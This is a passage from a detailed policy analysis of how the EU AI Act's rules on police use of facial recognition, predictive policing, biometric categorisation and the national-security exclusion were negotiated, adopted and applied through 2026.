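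The predictive policing clause became clearer but not much broader. If software ranked a man as a likely burglar, police could not open a criminal investigation into him for that reason alone, without reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts and without a meaningful human assessment. They could still send extra patrols to his street or stop him more often, because neither is a criminal investigation. The clause also joined the two conditions with "and", so, read literally, the ban applied only if both the suspicion and the human assessment were missing.

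Parliament gained more on oversight of real-time searches. Police would have to notify the market surveillance authority of each use, and the yearly figures would include how judges had ruled on requests. The Commission would publish an annual report, whereas in November the plan was only to send one to data protection authorities. It could also open inquiries on its own initiative or after a complaint. A judge could not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, but the text did not apply that limit to a police officer making an arrest.

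Removing "public security" was probably the largest concession to Parliament. It ruled out the argument that the Act did not cover ordinary policing. But the Council had not changed its position on recordings, and police still only needed to notify the authorities that they had deployed a system.

The document is only partly a wish list of the member states. Its section on real-time identification is labelled as based on "multiple discussions and input with co-legislators", meaning Parliament and the Council. The registration rules are attributed to a Commission compromise, and several police exceptions are marked "draft agreement", including the exception to the rule that two people must check a match. Whoever wrote these labels had an interest in making the package look more agreed than it was. Even so, the clauses on categorisation, predictive policing and emotion recognition have no such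 labels, and the Council's influence is easiest to see in them.

### The deal announced on 9 December

The negotiators announced a provisional agreement in the early hours of Saturday. The Council's press release, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023), described a longer list of bans, "but with the possibility" for police to use remote biometric identification in public, subject to safeguards. CEPA's *Landmark AI Deal*, by Euractiv's Luca Bertuzzi, presented the outcome as an exchange in which Parliament got bans in return for accepting the military and defence exemption and police use of biometric identification.

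The Council kept most of what it wanted on real-time identification. Police could use the technology to prevent terrorist attacks and to find victims or suspects of listed serious crimes, with prior authorisation and an assessment of the effect on fundamental rights. Emotion recognition remained legal for police and border authorities. The emergency use of systems that had not passed their conformity assessment also remained legal, and police registrations stayed in a non-public section of the database.

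Compared with the package on the table during the talks, Parliament had nevertheless won changes on three points:

- **Recordings.** Police could search stored footage only to find people convicted or suspected of a serious crime, according to Henning and to Biometric Update's *EU’s provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation*. The trilogue text had asked only for notification.
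- **Categorisation.** Early reports described a ban on sorting people by race, political opinion or religious belief, apparently without the exception for links to a crime.
- **Predictive policing.** The ban now covered assessments of a person's traits to predict whether they would commit a crime. It did not cover crime analytics or the use of aggregate data.

In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, Bertuzzi thought the rule on recordings was important because it would stop police from using recordings to avoid the limits on live searches. He expected similar conditions for both, though he had not seen an agreed text.

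Agence Europe judged that the Council "seemed to have the upper hand" on security. That is fair if the deal is compared with Parliament's vote in June, which rejected every exception for real-time identification. But the deal gave Parliament considerably more than the Council had offered during the trilogue, and Benifei's resistance to that offer appears to have worked.

Accounts of the national-security clause differed. eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act* followed the trilogue text, saying that the Act should not affect member states' competences in national security and that it excluded systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. Bertuzzi described a much broader exemption that let governments decide what national security was. He feared that national courts would apply it without the stricter review of the EU's Court of Justice. But the clause would itself be EU law, and national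 courts can ask the Court of Justice to interpret EU law, so the exemption would not have removed that review entirely. A source in Parliament later told Maggiore and colleagues that the fight over national security was "one of the toughest and we lost it".

These accounts could differ because the negotiators had announced a deal before finishing its text. Bertuzzi said some articles had no agreed wording and officials had at least four more weeks of technical drafting ahead, during which political points could still change.

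## What survived in the AI Act, and how it has been applied since

Officials kept drafting until late January 2024, by which time Belgium had taken over the presidency from Spain. White & Case's *The pre-final text of the EU’s AI Act leaked online* (2024) dates the leak of the near-final version to 22 January. On 26 January the presidency sent the ambassadors a final compromise text, which they approved on 2 February. A source told Agence Europe that there had been few last-minute changes (*AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*). Parliament endorsed the Act on 13 March and the Council on 21 May, according to European Sources Online. The Official Journal published it on 12 July as *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

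### The two texts compared

In the table, "tightened" means that the adopted Act restricts the authorities more than the 24 November text would have, and "loosened" means that it restricts them less. Article numbers refer to the adopted Act.

| Provision | 24 November text | Adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes of real-time searches, Article 5(1)(h) | Victims, imminent threats, listed offences | Same three, with changed limits | Partly tightened, partly loosened |
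| Crime list, Annex II | 13 offences | 16 offences | Loosened |
| Sentence threshold | Maximum of at least four years | Same | Kept |
| Deadline for urgent requests, Article 5(3) | 48 hours | 24 hours | Tightened |
| Who authorises, Article 5(3) | Court or independent administrative authority | Same, but the decision must be binding | Kept, with a small addition |
| Post identification, Article 26(10) | Notice to two authorities | Authorisation, with an exception | Tightened |
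| Predictive policing, Article 5(1)(d) | Ban on predictions that infringe rights | Ban on predictions based solely on profiling or personality | Tightened |
| Emotion recognition, Article 5(1)(f) | Ban at work and in education | Same | Kept |
| Biometric categorisation, Article 5(1)(g) | Ban without race; exception for a link to a crime | Ban with race; different police exception | Partly tightened, partly loosened |
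| Registration, Article 49 | Non-public section for police | Same | Kept |
| Emergency use before conformity assessment, Article 46 | No judge; review by the Commission | Same | Kept |
| Rights assessment, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private services | Also some banks and insurers | Kept for police, wider for companies |
| Large EU databases, Article 111(1) | Compliance by the end of 2030 | Same | Kept |
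| National security, Article 2(3) | Protects competences over public and national security | Drops public security; excludes systems used exclusively for national security | Partly tightened, partly loosened |

### Real-time searches

Police may now search for sexual exploitation victims of any age or sex, and for any missing person. The missing person need not be a crime victim, so police could look for a patient who had wandered out of a hospital.

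The Act drops attacks on critical infrastructure as a separate ground but makes the test for terrorism easier to meet. Spain's mandate required an imminent attack, while the Act also accepts a "genuine and foreseeable" threat, which could cover an attack that police expect at a festival a month away. For criminal investigations, the Act refers to a person suspected of an offence, so police can no longer use this ground to look for a witness.

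The AI Act kept environmental crime, organised or armed robbery, and sabotage from the six offences that the trilogue text had added to Spain's list, but dropped computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods. Maggiore and colleagues single out the "general reference" to environmental crime, which is indeed vague. The sentence threshold narrows it somewhat, since a minor pollution offence will seldom carry four years in prison.

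During the trilogue, the Council's package offered Parliament a rule that only judges could grant authorisation. The Act dropped that rule and returned to Spain's wording, which also let an administrative authority decide. It added only that such an authority's decision must be binding.

The urgent procedure became stricter. If police looking for the suspected kidnapper switched on the station's cameras at 10:00 on Monday, they would have to request authorisation by 10:00 on Tuesday, a day earlier than under Spain's text. They would also have to finish the rights assessment before switching the cameras on, because the Act lets them postpone only the registration. If the authority refused the request, they would have to delete the underlying data as well as the results.

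A late change in wording may matter more to the person arrested. The compromise text that the Council of the European Union circulated on 26 January barred the authorising court or authority from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match. The adopted sentence no longer specifies who takes the decision, so it should also cover an officer deciding on an arrest, whom the earlier wording left out.

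### Recordings, predictions and personal traits

Parliament gained most on searches of recordings, for which Spain had offered only notification. Under Article 26(10), police who search footage for a suspect or a convicted person need authorisation from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. They can request it in advance or within 48 hours. The Act also forbids untargeted searches that have no link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of an offence or a specific missing person.

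But police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect if they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This resembles the presidency's October idea of exempting the first identification of a perpetrator. If a camera filmed an unknown man forcing a victim into a car, police could run his face against their database without authorisation, but they would need it to search the city's recordings for a kidnapper they had already identified.

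The adopted article lets police seek authorisation to search recordings over "a criminal offence", which could include shoplifting, although early reports of the deal had said that only serious crimes would qualify. The authority would still have to consider whether the search was strictly necessary, and EU data protection law for police also restricts the use of biometric data.

The Act's ban on predictive policing is much stronger than Spain's version. It covers any assessment of the risk that a person will commit an offence, if it is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Police who bought software to rank residents as likely burglars from their profiles would break the law even if they never acted on the ranking. Under the trilogue text, they would have broken it only if they opened a criminal investigation.

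The exception to the ban covers software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, and only where that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts. Maggiore and colleagues describe it too broadly when they write that the Act allows crime-prediction systems as long as there is human oversight. An officer who merely approves a personality score does not meet the exception's conditions. The word "solely" in the ban still leaves room for argument, because a supplier can add other data to the profile. The ban does not cover predictions about places.

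Police kept an exception to the ban on biometric categorisation, although early reports suggested otherwise. The final clause, reproduced in *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Unlike the November and trilogue versions, it does not require a link to a crime or threat.

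The ban covers systems that categorise individual people to infer traits such as race or religion, while the exception covers the categorising of data. Read narrowly, the exception lets police sort a collection of photographs to make it easier to search, but not run software on a crowd to pick out people who look Muslim. Maggiore and colleagues read it broadly, as letting police use such systems on anyone. A court would have good reason to prefer the narrow reading, because the broad one would leave the ban almost without effect in policing, but the clause is loose enough for a police force to try the broad one.

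Spain's text on emotion recognition survived almost unchanged. The Act again bans the sale as well as the use of these systems for workplaces and schools, which the trilogue text had not done. Police and border authorities may use emotion recognition systems, which the Act classifies as high-risk.

### The exceptions that stayed

The presidency told the ambassadors in January that the compromise preserved all the law enforcement exceptions in the revised mandate. In return, according to a Council of the European Union note published by the Danish parliament, governments had to agree that either the data protection authorities or bodies set up under the conditions of the police data protection directive would supervise high-risk systems in law enforcement. Supervisors who answer to an interior ministry would probably not qualify, because the directive requires independence. Spain's text would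 have let governments choose whichever national body already oversaw the police.

The Act kept Spain's light version of the rights assessment. Parliament had it extended to banks and insurers that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but this did not affect police forces.

Statewatch describes the 2030 date as a "total exemption from the law" for the EU's large databases. This overstates the delay, because Article 111(1) leaves the Article 5 bans in force and, as adopted, covers only components put into service before 2 August 2027. The criticism is fair for the remaining requirements. These databases hold records on millions of travellers, visa applicants and asylum seekers, and the AI components covered need not meet the high-risk requirements until the end of the decade.

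### How national security returned to the exclusion

The adopted Article 2(3) combines Spain's clause with the kind of exclusion Spain had tried to replace. Its first paragraph protects the member states' competences over national security. Its second paragraph, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The third applies the same exclusion to systems that are not on the EU market but whose output is used in the EU.

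The text of 26 January included the words "or national security". This change restored a large part of what Spain had offered to give up. The Council of the European Union understated it in the accompanying note, describing the article as "fine tuned" to match the Data Act and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products. The Cyber Resilience Act was a precedent, since it excludes products developed exclusively for national security.

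Negotiators must have agreed on the clause between the trilogue package of 6–8 December, which excluded only military and defence uses, and 26 January, but the evidence does not settle when. In a Verfassungsblog post, the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou places the clause in the final stages of the trilogue. The presidency's note supports this, because it describes the January work as aligning the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, with articles already agreed. But eucrim's account of the announced deal mentioned an exclusion only for military and defence systems.

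Officials may have changed the article to match recital 12a, which, according to the presidency, had stayed as it was in the Council's mandate and placed national-security systems outside the Act. But the parliamentary source spoke of having "lost" this fight, which fits a political concession in December better than a drafting correction in January.

### A system that police also use

The national-security clause in the Council's general approach did not include the word "exclusively". The adopted version excludes an AI system only "where and in so far" as it is sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so the exclusion depends on each sale or use rather than on the software itself.

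If an intelligence service and a police force share a facial recognition system, the Act does not apply when the service uses it to follow a foreign spy, but does apply when detectives use it to find an armed robber. The manufacturer must comply with the Act because it sells the system for police work as well as national security. Under Recital 24, as quoted by DATUREX, a data protection consultancy, the intelligence service may still use such a system for national security.

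The Act also gives an intelligence service that buys face-scraping software more freedom than Spain's clause would have. The service does not have to justify an exemption from the ban, because the Act does not apply to uses that are exclusively for national security. The seller may also supply the software, unless it offers the same product to the police.

Counter-terrorism is harder to classify, because one search can serve both a criminal investigation and national security. The word "exclusively" suggests that the Act applies whenever police also have a law enforcement purpose. Article 5 supports this reading. It expressly permits real-time searches to prevent terrorist attacks, subject to authorisation, and that rule would have little use if every terrorist threat put a search outside the Act. The last sentence of recital 24 is worded more loosely, excluding police systems later used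 for national security without repeating "exclusively", but a recital can only help a court interpret an article, not override it.

### The dispute over Article 2(3)

Maggiore and colleagues read the clause as removing all restrictions on surveillance in public spaces if a state considers it necessary for national security. They warn that police could freely target climate demonstrations. An unnamed lawyer for the centre-right group in Parliament told them that the article "goes against every Constitution".

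The Act's national-security exemption depends on the purpose of a use, which a court can examine, and nothing in the text makes a government's own description of that purpose final. The EU's Court of Justice has also defined national security narrowly. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state against activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. In *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, a 2022 case against the Irish police, it held that even particularly serious crime does not count as a threat to national security. A road blockade by climate protesters would be very hard to fit into the court's definition.

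Vogiatzoglou makes a more precise objection in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, whose abstract concludes that the Act's national-security exclusion contravenes the Court's case law. Under that case law, a state acting entirely alone may fall outside EU rules, but a national measure that imposes duties on private companies in a field touching EU law remains subject to the Court's scrutiny, even if it serves national security. The AI Act, however, excludes national-security uses "regardless of the type of entity" involved. The abstract also mentions a future ruling that could reconcile the two.

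That conclusion is open to doubt, because the Court was interpreting an older directive on privacy in electronic communications, and the EU legislature may decide that a new law covers less than an old one. But the case law does show that the exclusion has limited reach. A telecoms company that must hand data to an intelligence service remains bound by EU data protection law, regardless of what the AI Act excludes. Vogiatzoglou likewise expects other laws, and the difficulty of separating national from public security, to limit the clause's effect.

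Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that it is incorrect to say "that because there are exceptions then things are allowed", because national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. He is right as a matter of law. Even where the Act excludes police use of facial recognition from its rules, police still need a basis in national law to scan faces. The European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exemption for national security, also binds all EU countries. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the Convention by using facial recognition to identify and arrest a peaceful protester.

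Ekker's reply is weaker as a prediction. Someone has to discover an unlawful search before a court can rule on it, and when the authorities treat a use as national security, they do not enter it in the Act's database or notify a supervisor. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told the same journalists that oversight mostly begins after a violation, and that the people affected are often unable to complain. Statewatch expects substantial litigation over this and other parts of the Act.

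### The law in force by late 2026

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, as KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024) sets out, and the penalties followed six months later. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its annual turnover, but each member state decides how far its public authorities can be fined, so a police force may face no fine.

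The Commission published guidelines on the bans on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 28* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation. They still influence national regulators. Germany's network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, based its overview *Prohibited practices* on them.

According to the agency's overview, the rules on remote identification, categorisation and individual risk assessment in law enforcement rest on the EU's power over data protection, while the other bans rest on its power over the internal market. Because Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU justice policy, the police rules do not bind Denmark, and they bind Ireland only where it takes part in the related EU cooperation. Both governments had argued in November 2023 for keeping the bans narrow.

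Elsewhere, real-time searches still need a national law. In Germany, the state of Hesse changed its police law in December 2024, and its police began live facial recognition near Frankfurt's main station in July 2025. They need a judge's order to search for missing people, victims of crimes such as abduction, and people suspected of planning terrorist attacks. These purposes closely follow the first two that Article 5 allows.

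In March 2025, Hungary's parliament passed a law aimed at Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people suspected of any minor offence, including attending a banned assembly. These offences fall far below the threshold in Annex II, so using real-time identification to find suspects would break the Act. Police submit pictures to a state forensic institute for comparison, and the government could argue that this is "post" rather than real-time identification. But the Act's definition of "real-time" includes "limited short delays", to prevent circumvention. The argument would probably fail if matches came back while a march was still under way, but it might succeed if they came back days later.

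The Act's protection is also least complete for post identification, because Article 26(10) does not yet apply. It is one of the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union (2026) adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including policing and border control. Until then, the Act requires police to get authorisation to search live images, but not to search the same cameras' recordings an hour later. Police must still follow data protection law and any stricter national rules.

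The delay also affects human oversight, logging and the general duty to assess effects on rights. Real-time searches are a partial exception because Article 5, which is already in force, makes a rights assessment a condition of authorisation. Police therefore probably cannot use the delay to skip that assessment.

The wait may be longer for older systems. Article 111(2) of the Act as adopted gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply, unless a system's design changes significantly before then. On that wording, if a police force keeps its existing facial recognition software, the authorisation rule for searching recordings might not apply to it until almost three years after December 2027.
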